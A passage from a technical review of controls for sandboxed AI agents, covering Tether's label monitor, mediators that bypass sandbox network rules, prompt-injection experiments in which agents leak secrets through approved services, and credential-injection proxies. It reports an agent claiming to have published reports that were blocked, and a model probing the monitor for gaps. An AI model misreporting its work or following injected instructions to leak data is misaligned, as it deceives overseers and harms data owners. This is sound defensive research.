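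The model can also carry information from one file to another. Tether therefore keeps a label T for everything that has entered the model's context. When a command prints a file f to the terminal, T becomes T ⊔ σ(f), because the model could repeat the content in any later command. Copying a file leaves T unchanged because the model never receives the content. The full rule for uploading a file f requires T ⊔ σ(f) ⊑ Public, with exceptions for approved hosts.

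Suppose a script in the inventory task checks the inventory and prints "3 errors". Tether treats all output from a process that has read the inventory as derived from it, so T rises to Sensitive. None of Tether's actions lowers T, so from then on the upload rule blocks even a status report unrelated to the inventory. The usual solution is declassification, which deliberately lowers a label. Sistla and colleagues left it out because their benchmark policy did not need it, and they expect it to be easy to add. Someone would still have to decide which results are harmless enough to declassify.

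### Running a command on trial

To update the labels, the monitor needs to know what a command does. Its text is an unreliable guide, but running it could already cause the harm. Tether therefore runs each command on trial:

1. It starts the command in a copy-on-write layer. The command can read the existing files, but all its changes go to a temporary directory.
2. A tracing program records the system calls of the command and its child processes, and a local proxy holds each outgoing request.
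3. A component called Isolate translates these records into abstract actions. There are 11 kinds, including reads, copies, uploads and increases in privilege.
4. The monitor checks the actions against the policy and updates the labels.
5. If the policy permits every action, Tether commits the changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards them.

Network requests can't wait until the end, because a command may need the reply before it can continue. When the proxy holds a request, Tether checks the actions up to that point and then forwards or drops the request.

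Isolate infers copies by keeping a set of the files each process has read. A pipe passes this set to the next process. When a process writes to a file, Isolate infers an ordinary write if the set is empty, a copy if it contains one file, and a combination if it contains several. When a process sends a request, Isolate infers an upload of every file in the set. The copy program, a shell pipeline and a Python script can therefore all produce the same abstract action.

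If a script reads `a.txt` and later writes `b.txt`, Isolate assumes that data flowed from one to the other, even if the script wrote something unrelated. This assumption is deliberately cautious because system calls show that a process read a file, but not what it did with the content.

The prototype decrypts HTTPS only for the simulated services in the experiments, so general use would require a decrypting proxy like OpenShell's. It stops tracing when the main command ends, so the policy has to block background processes that would keep running afterward. It also blocks some methods of moving data that its tracer cannot follow.

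### Results on recorded agent runs

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded runs from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest contains system administration tasks, and LinuxArena contains software engineering tasks in copies of production environments. The agent does only its main task in benign runs, but also pursues a harmful side task in adversarial ones. All runs used the same rules, with labels and allowlists based on the description of each main task.

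The researchers compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model (Claude Sonnet 5 in this test) reviews the agent's actions. They ran Auto Mode once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

| | MonitoringBenchHonest | LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial runs blocked: Tether | 199 of 199 | 145 of 145 |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 142 of 145 (97.9%) |
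| Auto Mode with the policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 143 of 145 (98.6%) |
| Benign runs blocked: Tether | 5 of 218 (2.3%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 77 of 218 (35.3%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| Auto Mode with the policy | 32 of 218 (14.7%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Tether is clearly better on the first benchmark. The comparison is closer on LinuxArena, where Auto Mode with the policy missed two attacks but blocked only a third as many benign runs as Tether.

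The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action, which excludes many of the cases that would be hardest for it. According to Sistla and colleagues, no formal monitor could recognize the harm in 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs, because doing so requires a judgement about content, such as whether a change to a file the agent may edit is malicious. A further 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involve background processes or databases, whose effects Tether does not model. A stricter policy can detect these operations and block them or ask the user, but it can't distinguish the harmful ones from the rest. The paper does not make clear which totals these percentages refer to, so they can't be used to calculate how many attacks Tether would stop overall.

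The false positive rates may also be optimistic, because the researchers refined their policy on benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too much benign work, and the paper reports no test on held-out tasks. Of the 74 benign runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved unrequested edits to protected files and 7 involved hosts not declared in the task. Sistla and colleagues consider these 57 refusals correct. The other 17 involved reads of sensitive files, often by a search command that opens every file on the system. After such a read, Tether assumes that the agent has seen secrets and blocks its later actions.

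Even a low false positive rate is a problem when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, Tether, with its overall rate of 4.7%, would wrongly block about 47 runs for every real attack.

Recorded runs also can't show how an agent would respond to a refusal. In a separate experiment with ten tasks, a model tried to get past the monitor. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether, as the researchers fixed the gaps they found. The test covered only actions within Tether's scope, and the researchers also used it to guide their fixes, so the final 0% is weak evidence that a different attacker would find no gaps.

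The paper doesn't report how much time Tether adds to each command. It mentions only that the tracing program, strace, slowed the experiments and that faster alternatives exist. For an agent that runs dozens of commands a minute, the delay could determine whether the design is practical.

### What Tether's proofs cover

Tether's policy language is part of Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The monitor runs the same definitions that the proofs are based on.

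Some proofs apply to every policy in the language. For example, adding a permissive rule never overrides a refusal, the order of the rules does not matter, and a refused action leaves all labels unchanged. Sistla and colleagues also proved seven properties of the benchmark policy, which has 24 rules and many exceptions. These properties hold for any starting labels and for sequences of any length. One is that data that starts out as Sensitive can reach only local hosts and the application's own services. A language model helped to write these proofs, but Lean checks every step, so a mistake by the model can't produce a false result.

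All these proofs are about abstract actions, so they don't establish that Isolate translates system calls correctly. If Isolate misses a copy, the file's label stays too low, and the monitor allows an upload it should refuse. To look for such errors, the researchers generated workflows with a known flow of data, carried out each step by a randomly chosen method, and compared Tether's labels and decisions with the correct ones. This kind of testing can't rule out remaining errors.

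The proofs also take the initial labels as given. The default label in the benchmark policy is Public, so if nobody marks the inventory as Sensitive, Tether will let the agent send it to GitHub without violating any of the proven properties.

### Event histories and labels compared

Dogwood and Tether are each good at something the other does badly.

| | Event history (Dogwood) | Labels (Tether) |
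|---|---|---|
| Spending caps and call limits | Built-in sums and counts | Possible future extension |
| Tests or approval before an action | One rule | No record of completed steps |
| Data copied through several files | One pattern for each kind of chain, or one overly broad rule | One rule |
| Typical false alarm | A harmless upload after a sensitive read | A harmless upload after a command has printed a sensitive result |
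| Main work for the operator | Choosing the right events and time windows | Labelling files and hosts, and listing exceptions |

Operators concerned mainly with money or procedure would therefore do better with an event history, while those concerned mainly with confidential data would do better with labels. FORGE can handle both data flow and required steps if something supplies accurate dependencies. A component like Isolate could perhaps supply them for shell commands, though neither paper tests the combination.

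None of these policies is easy to write. Brooker admits that Dogwood's rules can look hard to read and write, and he relies on coding agents to draft them. Palumbo and colleagues offer automatic translation from ordinary language into Datalog. Sistla and colleagues also had a language model propose their rules, and they note that practical policies for SELinux, an access control system for Linux, took around five years to develop. Someone still has to review drafted rules for errors, such as summing responses instead of requests. Tether's proofs make this review easier, because a person can read a short statement of what must never happen and let Lean check the 24 rules against it.

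Each design also adds code that has to work correctly. FORGE depends on the instrumentation that intercepts actions, the tracking of dependencies and the monitor. Tether's trusted computing base includes the kernel, the tracing layer, the copy-on-write file system, the proxy, Isolate, and Lean's compiler and runtime. Much of this added code is hard to avoid, because a monitor that follows data across files and the network needs a component in each of those channels. Fixed limits beneath the monitor can reduce the damage from a fault. If Isolate misses a copy, a separate egress proxy with a short allowlist can still prevent the inventory from being sent anywhere except GitHub.

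## External API calls: whether approving the destination is enough

The inventory task needs GitHub for the status report, so the operator has to approve that destination. The route a call takes out of the sandbox then determines whether anything checks the content of the request.

### Three routes to an external service

A program in the sandbox can make the call itself and send it through the egress proxy, where the operator's connection-level and request-level rules apply.

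The agent can also call a tool that runs outside the sandbox, behind a gateway. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that holds the policy and the users' keys on a separate machine, where the agent cannot read or rewrite them. Its rules cover the caller's role, the call's path, URL or recipient, and the rate of calls. For example, even if a user has permission to fetch web pages, the gateway refuses every fetch when the list of permitted URLs is empty. Most of these rules still concern where a call goes.

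Finally, with a host mediator, the agent proposes an HTTP request as a tool call, a guard checks it, and the mediator sends it from the host. The sandbox's network rules don't affect the request because it never uses the sandbox's network. Unlike a gateway tool, which usually does one defined job, a general mediator sends whatever request the agent composes.

| Route | Rules that apply | Information available to the check | Usually missing |
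|---|---|---|---|
| Egress proxy | Network rules | Host, port and program; after decryption also method, path and body | The user, the task and the origin of the data |
| Gateway tool | Rules on tool calls | Tool name, arguments and user | The agent's actions inside the sandbox |
| Host mediator | The guard's rules and any rules of the mediator's own | The complete request, including the body | The origin of the data |

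The service that receives the call can also check it. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), however, the service can often identify only the credential holder, not the chain of users and agents behind the request.

A script that opens its own connection produces no structured request for a mediator to send, so only the sandbox and its proxy can restrict that traffic.

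### How a mediator changes the logic

Suppose a guard and a sandbox both restrict outgoing requests. Let G be the set of requests that the guard allows, and S the set that the sandbox allows. If every request has to pass both, the requests that get out are

G ∩ S

Another layer in the same series can only make this set smaller, so adding layers looks safe. A mediator is different because it opens a second way out. Let M be the set of requests that the mediator's own rule allows. If the guard checks mediated requests too, the total becomes

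(G ∩ S) ∪ (G ∩ M) = G ∩ (S ∪ M)

The sandbox no longer restricts any request that the mediator will send. If the mediator has no rule of its own, M contains every request and the total is G, so only the guard restricts requests.

Singh and Srinivasa (2026) describe the same effect in words and test it in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, though the notation is not from the literature. In their example, an agent must send a status report to an approved service and receives an injected instruction to include a secret. The guard checks only the destination, and the sandbox has no network access.

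| Request | Guard and sandbox in series | With a mediator that has no rule | With a mediator that allows only the known report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report, to the approved service | Refused | Sent | Sent |
| The report and a secret, to the approved service | Refused | Sent | Refused |
| The report, to another host | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Singh and Srinivasa call this a confused-deputy problem, because the mediator uses its network access for a client that has none.

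A gateway can have the same effect if it is the sandbox's only exit, as in Brooker's design. Tigera's *NVIDIA OpenShell Secures the Agent. Who Governs the Fleet?*, an untested vendor proposal, applies the same idea to OpenShell. The sandbox then has no separate rules for each external service, so the gateway's rules alone determine what reaches each one.

### What Singh and Srinivasa tested

Singh and Srinivasa gave an agent small jobs in a code repository, with tools for listing, reading and writing files, running shell commands and sending HTTP requests. In the attack tasks, a document, a script or a tool result contained an injected instruction. Each workspace also held a made-up secret that changed with every run. The agent was allowed to read the secret, since real agents often have to read configuration files, but was not supposed to send it out. Two local web servers simulated external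 services, one approved for reports and the other forbidden.

The researchers compared five configurations:

- no controls;
- a guard that refused calls to the forbidden service, writes to protected files and certain shell commands, but did not check what the agent sent to the approved service;
- a sandbox with no network and with the protected files mounted read-only;
- the guard and the sandbox together, with a mediator that sent whatever requests the guard approved;
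- the same combination with a content check, which refused any request containing a line copied from the secrets file.

Each task ran twice in each configuration, first with 11 tasks (110 runs) and then with 30 (300 runs). A run counted as harmful if the secret reached either server, if any request reached the forbidden server, or if the agent changed a protected file. A task without an injection counted as a benign success if it passed a fixed test, which for upload tasks included delivery.

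| Configuration | Harm, 110 runs | Benign success, 110 runs | Harm, 300 runs | Benign success, 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 7/14 | 8/8 | 12/36 | 24/24 |
| Guard | 2/14 | 8/8 | 6/36 | 24/24 |
| Sandbox | 0/14 | 6/8 | 0/36 | 12/24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2/14 | 8/8 | 4/36 | 24/24 |
| The same with a content check | 0/14 | 8/8 | 2/36 | 24/24 |

The sandbox prevented all observed harm, but it also stopped every legitimate upload. In the larger cohort, all 12 benign runs that needed the network failed and all 12 local ones succeeded. The mediator let every legitimate upload through, but it also delivered secrets along with them.

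The larger cohort also shows that the mediator bypassed the sandbox's network controls but not its file controls. With the guard alone, the six harmful runs consisted of four disclosures and two changes to protected files. Adding the sandbox and the mediator eliminated the file changes but left all four disclosures. This fits the formula, because the mediator handled only HTTP requests, and file writes still had to satisfy both the guard and the sandbox.

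The content check stopped both disclosures in the smaller cohort without causing any benign task to fail. In the larger cohort, it missed two disclosures, both from repeats of the same task. The agent sent the secret unchanged but left out the rest of the line containing it, and the check looked only for complete lines.

A zero in the table does not mean a control stopped every attack, because even with no controls, half of the attack runs in the smaller cohort and two thirds in the larger one did no harm. Singh and Srinivasa calculate that the true rate could be as high as about 19% for a result of 0 out of 14, and about 8% for 0 out of 36. They apply these limits only to their own test tasks.

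### The same test with SafeAgents and OpenShell

The guard in those runs was a small set of rules written by the researchers, so a better guard might have noticed the secret. They therefore repeated the test with SafeAgents, a guard that scans proposed tool calls and refers some to a language model that judges them. OpenShell provided the sandbox. The follow-up had 80 runs across six attack tasks and two benign ones. The judge failed to produce a usable verdict in 12 runs, which the researchers left unscored.

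| Configuration | Harm among valid attack runs | Harm if every unscored run were harmful | Benign success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive sandbox, no guard | 10/12 | 10/12 | 4/4 |
| SafeAgents | 4/8 | 8/12 | 4/4 |
| Restrictive OpenShell | 0/12 | 0/12 | 2/4 |
| Both, no mediator | 0/9 | 3/12 | 2/4 |
| Both, with a mediator | 2/7 | 7/12 | 4/4 |

Here too, OpenShell contained the attacks that SafeAgents missed but also blocked the uploads. The mediator restored the uploads but let through two disclosures, each of which included the whole secrets file in an altered form. The missing verdicts make it impossible to tell how much SafeAgents contributed, but they don't explain these two disclosures. Neither request reached the judge, which SafeAgents consults only about calls in which the scanner has found something.

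The 12 failures probably occurred because the judge could write at most 256 tokens per verdict. When the researchers replayed its 18 cases with that limit, the same 12 failed, but with a limit of 2,048 tokens the judge blocked all 18.

The mediator was part of the researchers' own harness and had no rule about content. OpenShell did what its policy specified, so the results do not reveal a flaw in it. They show that replacing a simple guard with an elaborate one does not necessarily close the gap that a mediator opens.

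### Approving an exact message

Singh and Srinivasa also tried a mediator that authorizes content. It accepted only four exact messages, sent to one path on one service. The messages were variants of a status line, with or without an encoded copy of a public file. They tested the mediator on one attack task and its benign counterpart, running each twice.

Both secrets and both legitimate reports arrived when the mediator was unrestricted, and nothing arrived under the exact rule. The legitimate reports had the right content, but the rule required a real line break and the agent had written a backslash followed by the letter n, as the project's README displayed it.

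The researchers then changed the rule to ignore these formatting differences when comparing the content with the approved text. In four new runs, the mediator delivered both legitimate reports and refused both attacks. In an earlier attempt with the revised rule, one benign run used up its steps before trying to send anything. Strict formatting, rather than content checking itself, had therefore caused the loss of reports under the original rule.

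This is encouraging but covers very little. The researchers revised the rule after seeing what had gone wrong, and it recognizes a single fixed, public message. A rule that let the agent describe the day's test failures in its own words would have to be much broader, which would make it easier for a secret to get through.

### Measuring what arrived

A guard's log does not reliably show harm. The log in the central example accurately records an approved call to an approved service, but does not show that a secret was disclosed. In a separate 24-run test, Singh and Srinivasa used SafeAgents with its scanner turned off, and its proxy allowed all 32 calls, including those that disclosed the secret in both runs of one attack. They therefore based their results on the requests that the two servers received and on comparisons of the files before and after each run.

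Task tests and the agent's own account can also mislead. In the 110-run cohort, all 70 attack runs passed the test for the user's own task, including the 11 harmful ones, so a user who checked only the finished work would have missed the harm. All four times the exact-message rule blocked a report, the agent claimed to have published it.

Recording deliveries is not enough, because someone still has to recognize a secret among them. In a further study of 72 runs, the researchers' detector found five disclosures of an altered secret, and a later, more thorough search found three more. Two of those three came from runs with the guard alone, raising the number of harmful runs in that group from 2 to 4 out of 6. A detector that looks for the same patterns as the control it evaluates would probably miss the same leaks. The researchers' records also omit the ends of very long requests and any file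 change that the agent reversed before the run finished.

Success rates can similarly hide refusals of tool calls in benign runs. In the 72-run study, every configuration succeeded in 2 of 6 benign runs by the strictest criterion, and most of the failures came from the same formatting quirk. But one configuration refused ten tool calls in its benign runs, while the guard alone refused none.

### How far the results go

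The evidence is a counterexample to the idea that approving a destination is enough, but it can't be used to estimate how often that approach fails. All runs used one small open-weight model on a local machine. The researchers wrote the tasks, most of which they had used before, and the attacks did not adapt to the defences. Each task ran only twice per configuration, so the sandbox's two failures in the smaller cohort are the same upload task failing in both runs. The leak was also partly built into the setup, since the mediator had no rule about content. The runs do show that a model followed the injected instruction through the approved channel, and that one simple content check failed to stop it every time.

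Both researchers work at Suprep AI Labs. They do not say who makes SafeAgents, and their paper has no statement of competing interests, so they may have a commercial interest in the guard, although the results they report for it are unfavorable. The data are not yet public, and nobody else appears to have repeated the study.

The confinement system in *Names Are Not Objects*, however, has the same weakness. It controls where data can go but not what form it takes. Two attacks on it still succeeded, both by a component that was allowed to read a secret and send requests to an approved endpoint.

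### Remedies and their cost to legitimate work

Where possible, the simplest safeguard is to keep secrets out of the sandbox. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026), a study of security-testing agents, argues that if a sandbox is short-lived and holds nothing sensitive, the operator needs only an egress proxy outside it. Detailed rules on individual commands would then add friction but little security. This is reasonable for such agents, but the inventory task cannot meet the condition because the agent has to read the inventory.

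An empty sandbox also doesn't limit what a request does on the service that receives it. The Coalition for Secure AI recounts a case from August 2026 in which a consumer agent cancelled a stranger's reservation through a gym's booking service, which did not check whose reservation it was. No secret was involved, and a destination rule could not have distinguished this cancellation from a legitimate one, though a rule on the content of the request could have.

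If the agent needs both the secret and the service, the operator can choose among several checks on content.

| Remedy | What it requires of a message | Evidence on legitimate work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed message format | It matches an approved text | 0 of 2 reports delivered under the exact rule, 2 of 2 under the revised one | Suits only predictable messages |
| Content rule | It contains no complete line from the secrets file | No loss in 32 benign runs | Misses partial copies and altered forms |
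| Labels | None of its sources is sensitive | Tether blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of benign runs in two benchmarks | Needs correct labels and complete tracking |
| Human approval | A person agrees to it | Not measured in these tests | Takes attention, and people approve carelessly |

The figures come from different tasks and models, so they can't be used to rank the remedies, but they show a trade-off. The content rule missed some secrets but didn't interfere with legitimate work, while the exact format let no secrets through but rejected harmless reports.

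A language model can also check the content of requests. Brex's *CrabTrap* describes a proxy that the company built for its own agents, which uses a model to judge outgoing requests. The model could flag a message that no fixed pattern covers, but it has the same weaknesses as other model reviewers.

Labels still work when data changes form because they track where it came from, not what it looks like. How much legitimate work they block depends on how precisely the monitor follows the data. In their 72-run study, Singh and Srinivasa tried a very crude substitute, a rule that refused all HTTP requests and shell commands once the agent had opened the secrets file. The rule prevented every observed disclosure, but it also accounted for the ten refusals in benign runs. In both benign runs where it intervened, the agent ran out of steps. A tool-call check can also include tracking. The survey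 *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes ToolFence, which checks where the sensitive values in a call's arguments came from.

Human approval is the most flexible remedy because a person can judge a message that no rule anticipated. But the reviewer has to see the content and understand it. A prompt that shows only the destination has the same flaw as a guard that checks only the destination, and a reviewer can't easily tell whether a long encoded attachment contains a public file or a secret.

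### Binding approval to the whole request

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) presents a mediator with a far stricter rule. When the agent reads a sensitive document, a gateway stores the text and returns a reference number and a short summary. The agent can use these to plan and can tell the mediator to send the document, but it cannot use the number to retrieve the text.

To send something, the agent proposes an action. The gateway adds the user, the session and other details to form a complete request ρ, which also covers the recipient, the channel and the version of the document. It then computes

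h = HMAC(k, ρ)

where HMAC is a standard function that produces a short code from a message and a secret key k. A policy engine approves or refuses exactly this h. Before sending, the mediator computes the code again from the request in front of it. If anyone has changed the recipient or any other field since the approval, the codes differ and the mediator refuses. In the terms used above, M shrinks to requests that have an individual, unused approval.

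Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw with GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 31.48% to 0.64%, while the success rate on benign tasks fell from 70.10% to 60.82%. On AgentLeak, which tests for leaks in multi-agent systems, the share of attacked scenarios with a leak fell from 93.95% to 3.23%. When the researchers removed the reference numbers but kept the approval step, secrets again leaked between agents in about a fifth of a small sample of attacks, because the model already had the text before the approval step checked the outgoing request.

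A loss of nine percentage points on benign tasks is substantial, and the scores don't include the attention users must give to confirming risky actions. The four attacks that still succeeded on AgentDojo all stayed within the policy. In three of them, the attacker chose the recipient or other target of a permitted type of action. Binding an approval to a request guarantees that the mediator sends what the policy engine approved, but it doesn't stop a harmful request that the policy allows.

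The design suits a coding agent less well than an office assistant that forwards invoices. If compilers and scripts have to process the inventory, the raw file must be in the sandbox, and a reference number no longer protects it. *Names Are Not Objects* suggests dividing the work so that no component has both sensitive data and a way to send it out. The paper's system can already give each component different tools, but giving each one its own endpoint rules would require separate mediator configurations.

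### An experiment that would settle the matter

No published test compares these remedies on the same tasks. A decisive test would keep the agent, sandbox and mediator constant and change only the mediator's rule on content: no rule, a pattern check, a fixed format, labels, or approval by real reviewers who also have other work. It would use several current models, because a small model following injected text is weak evidence that they would too.

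People who did not design the defences should write the tasks. Most tasks should require a legitimate message whose content varies, because a single fixed message favours the fixed format. The attackers should know the rule and be free to adapt to it. Investigators would examine everything that reached the receiving service, using a broader search for altered secrets than any of the rules uses. They would also count completed tasks, refused messages and delayed messages.

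*Permission Denied* (2026) tests coding agents behind an allowlist of 205 domains. Before each agent starts, automatic probes confirm that every restriction blocks what it should, that attempts to get around it fail, and that permitted operations still work. This precaution keeps a faulty set-up from being counted as a failure of the agent or a success of the defence.

To conclude with 95% confidence that a rule lets through fewer than 1% of attacks like those tested, investigators would need to run about 299 independent attacks without a disclosure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Repeats of one task would not count as independent. If labels passed that test and let through nearly as many legitimate messages as a destination-only rule, operators could let agents write freely to approved services. If only fixed formats passed, an agent with access to secrets could send little more than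 prepared messages without human review.

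## External API calls: who should hold the credential

GitHub accepts the status report only if the upload carries a credential, meaning a key or token that proves which account is making the request. The sandbox has little control over what the agent does with that credential. At Nav, Norway's labour and welfare administration, coding agents run on developers' laptops with real credentials. Nav's *Your sandbox confines the process, not the token* (2026) describes a confined agent that pushes code directly to a project's main branch. The program is permitted, the host is on the allowlist and the token is valid, so no rule about files or system calls stops the push. The agent can therefore do harm through any service that accepts its token.

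A token also works outside the sandbox. If the agent includes it in a message, whoever reads the message may be able to use it from another computer, where none of the operator's limits apply.

### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement is to put the key in an environment variable or a file that the agent's programs can read. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) calls this the least secure method, because the operator has to trust that the sandbox never sends the key out. Even careful teams sometimes consider this method. One Nav repository's settings file includes a request for read access to a developer's Google Cloud credential, though the request has no effect until the developer accepts it.

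A workload identity token proves which job is running. The agent exchanges it for a short-lived access token, and the operator can invalidate the identity token when the job ends. Many services don't support identity tokens directly, so operators may have to build their own exchange service, as Cloudflare notes.

If an access token lasts 15 minutes, a thief has at most 15 minutes to use it, while a permanent key works until someone notices the theft. But a short lifetime does little against an attacker who controls the agent, because the agent can keep exchanging its identity token for new access tokens until the job ends.

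Giving an agent a short-lived credential can be pointless if the agent can also read a stored credential that lets it obtain new ones. In Help Net Security's interview *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, warns that a refresh token is a long-lived secret because a program can exchange it for new access tokens. He also advises tying each token to the machine or container that requested it, so that a copy is useless elsewhere. *agent-aws*, one developer's project, gives an agent short-lived AWS credentials without administrator rights and hides the developer's own AWS directory, because the login stored there could be used to create administrator credentials.

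With credential injection, the key stays outside the sandbox, and a proxy adds it to each outgoing request. The agent has at most a placeholder.

A signing service never releases the key, even to the remote service. Docker's sandboxes use one for SSH, which git can use to push code. The user's SSH agent, a program that holds private keys, runs on the host, and Docker forwards its socket into the sandbox. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, processes inside can request signatures but can't read or copy the keys. An SSH login signature covers data unique to one connection, so a stolen signature can't be used to open another connection. A commit signature stays valid, however, and other people will take it as proof that the user approved the change.

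| Arrangement | What a leak gives away | What a hijacked agent can do without a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Key in the environment | Everything the key permits, from any machine, until someone revokes it | Everything the key permits and the network rules let through |
| Short-lived token | The same, until the token expires | The same, with new tokens until the job ends |
| Key injected by a proxy | A placeholder that is useless elsewhere | Anything the key permits, in requests to which the proxy adds it |
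| Signing service | Individual signatures | Log in and sign commits as the user, within the network rules |

The arrangements differ greatly in what a leak costs, but much less in what a hijacked agent can do from inside the sandbox.

### One request through Cloudflare's proxy

In April 2026 Cloudflare added programmable egress proxies, called outbound Workers, to its sandboxes. The operator writes a short JavaScript function, or handler, for each host. This one adapts Cloudflare's example to the inventory task:

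```js
"api.github.com": async (request, env, ctx) => {
  const path = new URL(request.url).pathname;
  if (request.method !== "PUT" ||
      path !== "/repos/acme/ops/contents/report.txt") {
    return new Response("Not allowed", { status: 403 });
  }
  const key = await env.KEYS.get(ctx.containerId);
  const withKey = new Request(request);
  withKey.headers.set("Authorization", `Bearer ${key}`);
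  return fetch(withKey);
}
```

An upload then goes through seven steps:

1. In the sandbox, curl sends the report to `api.github.com` without a token.
2. Cloudflare intercepts the connection and decrypts it, using a certificate authority that it created for this sandbox alone. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* explains that the authority's private key stays in a separate process.
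3. If the operator has set a list of allowed hosts, Cloudflare refuses all others. GitHub is on the list, so the handler runs.
4. The handler checks the method and path, and refuses everything except an upload of the report file.
5. The handler looks up the key for the sandbox that sent the request. Cloudflare supplies the sandbox's identifier, so the agent can't simply claim to be another sandbox.
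6. The handler copies the request and writes the key into the `Authorization` header, replacing any value the agent put there.
7. The handler sends the copy to GitHub and passes the reply back to curl.

The operator can replace the key at any time without touching the sandbox, because the next request uses the new one.

Cloudflare's injection example has no check like the one in step 4. It adds the token to every request for the host, so an agent could delete a repository as easily as upload a report if the token permits both. A separate Cloudflare example does check methods and allows only `GET` requests.

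Overwriting the header in step 6 also helps control where data goes. A host allowlist doesn't determine which account a request uses. An attacker could place a token for their own GitHub account in text the agent reads, and the agent could use it to send the inventory to the attacker's repository on an approved host. If the proxy replaces that token, GitHub treats the request as the operator's. Docker's proxy also overwrites the header on HTTPS requests, but it forwards plain HTTP requests with whatever credentials the agent supplied.

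### Placeholder keys

Some programs will not start without a key, so many sandboxes supply a placeholder that the proxy later replaces. According to Help Net Security, the agent in Strands Box holds placeholder tokens, and the gateway swaps in the real ones. The gateway also signs requests to AWS. Replacing a placeholder would not be enough there, because each request carries a signature computed from its contents with the secret key.

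The proxy needs rules about where in a request it may replace a placeholder with the real key. In August 2026, Docker replaced placeholders for custom secrets anywhere in a request to an approved host. If an agent had written one into a public comment there, the proxy would have published the real key. Docker now replaces these placeholders only in the headers configured for each secret.

Some APIs don't take the key in a header. Telegram's bot API, for example, takes it in the URL path. NVIDIA's *Providers* explains that OpenShell's proxy therefore also replaces placeholders in paths and query parameters. The proxy rejects any request with a placeholder it can't resolve. OpenShell has since added an option to replace placeholders in text bodies, which NVIDIA recommends only for services that require it.

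The remote service can also expose the real key to the agent by returning it in a reply, for instance in an error message that repeats the request's headers. When Docker's proxy has inserted a custom secret, it searches the reply for the original value and three common encodings of it, and masks any match. Docker acknowledges that this can miss a key that the service splits across several fields, and that the proxy doesn't inspect WebSocket messages. OpenShell's proxy leaves replies unchanged.

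### Calls to the model

An agent's calls to its own model are usually external API calls too, and they need a paid key. OpenShell sends them through the reserved address `inference.local`, which has stricter rules than OpenShell's ordinary network route.

NVIDIA's *Inference Routing* gives an example in which a sandboxed program sends "unused" as its API key and "anything" as the model name. OpenShell's router replaces these with the real key and the model that the operator chose, and removes all headers except a few that the provider needs. It also accepts only certain methods and paths. With Anthropic as the provider, it permits only `POST` requests to `/v1/messages`, so the agent can't use the key for other parts of the provider's API.

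NVIDIA advises against also listing the provider's host in the ordinary network rules, because an agent with a stolen or hardcoded key could then call the provider directly. If the key belonged to an attacker, the contents of the agent's requests would go to the attacker's account.

Every sandbox on one OpenShell gateway uses the same provider and model. The provider presumably receives the same key from all of them, so its records would not show which agent made a call.

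### The proxy as a confused deputy

Thakker recommends injection but thinks operators can easily get it wrong. He calls a proxy that adds credentials to any request from the agent "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". Like the compiler in Hardy's story, the proxy has authority that its client lacks, and the client chooses how to use that authority. He also objects that a single shared credential makes all agents look identical in the logs, and that storing keys on the same host as the agent only moves them.

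Set notation helps to show how far the objection goes. Let K be the requests that the key authorizes at the remote service, E the requests that can leave the sandbox, and P the requests to which the proxy adds the key. A hijacked agent with the key in its environment can make any request in

K ∩ E

and if the key leaks, the thief can make any request in K from elsewhere. With injection, the agent is limited to

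K ∩ E ∩ P

This is never larger than K ∩ E. So for one agent with one key, having the proxy inject the key is no worse than giving it to the agent, as long as the proxy is secure. But if P includes every request to an approved host, injection may be no better at preventing misuse from inside.

The objection is stronger when a proxy serves many agents, because anyone who takes over the proxy can use all of the agents' keys. Thakker's point about the shared host is weaker against Docker, because its agents would first have to break out of a virtual machine.

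Hiding the key may also make operators less careful about its permissions. In Docker's instructions for GitHub, users supply the token from their own GitHub command-line tool, and by default it is available to all of their sandboxes. The proxy adds the token to requests to six domains, including one for publishing short texts. The agent never sees the token, but it can use all of the token's permissions on GitHub.

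### Reducing the agent's authority

Thakker's first remedy is a separate identity for each agent. An agent that does a job for the business gets only the permissions for that job. One that sorts support tickets, for example, might be able to read the whole queue but change only routing and labels. An agent working for one person sends that person's identity along with its own, and may do only what both are allowed to do. The logs then show both names. Thakker rules out letting the agent use the person's login, because nobody could then tell the agent's actions from the person's.

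Cloudflare's lookup by sandbox identifier supports this approach only if the operator stores a different key for each sandbox. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, has a sandbox proxy that can add attribution headers to requests. These headers would identify the agent in the remote service's logs only if the service records them.

Narrower permissions shrink K. In LangChain's system, an operator can give a sandbox access through a service key. Narrowing the key's role narrows the sandbox's access, and deleting the key ends it. For the inventory task, the company could create a GitHub personal access token limited to one repository. Such a token can't be limited to a single file, so the path check in step 4 is still useful.

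A destination list shrinks E, but it has to match the credentials, and not every product does this automatically. NVIDIA's *Providers v2* explains that attaching a credential to an OpenShell sandbox adds matching network rules only if the operator has enabled a setting for this. Otherwise, the operator maintains the credentials and network rules separately. A destination list also doesn't restrict what the agent can do at an approved host.

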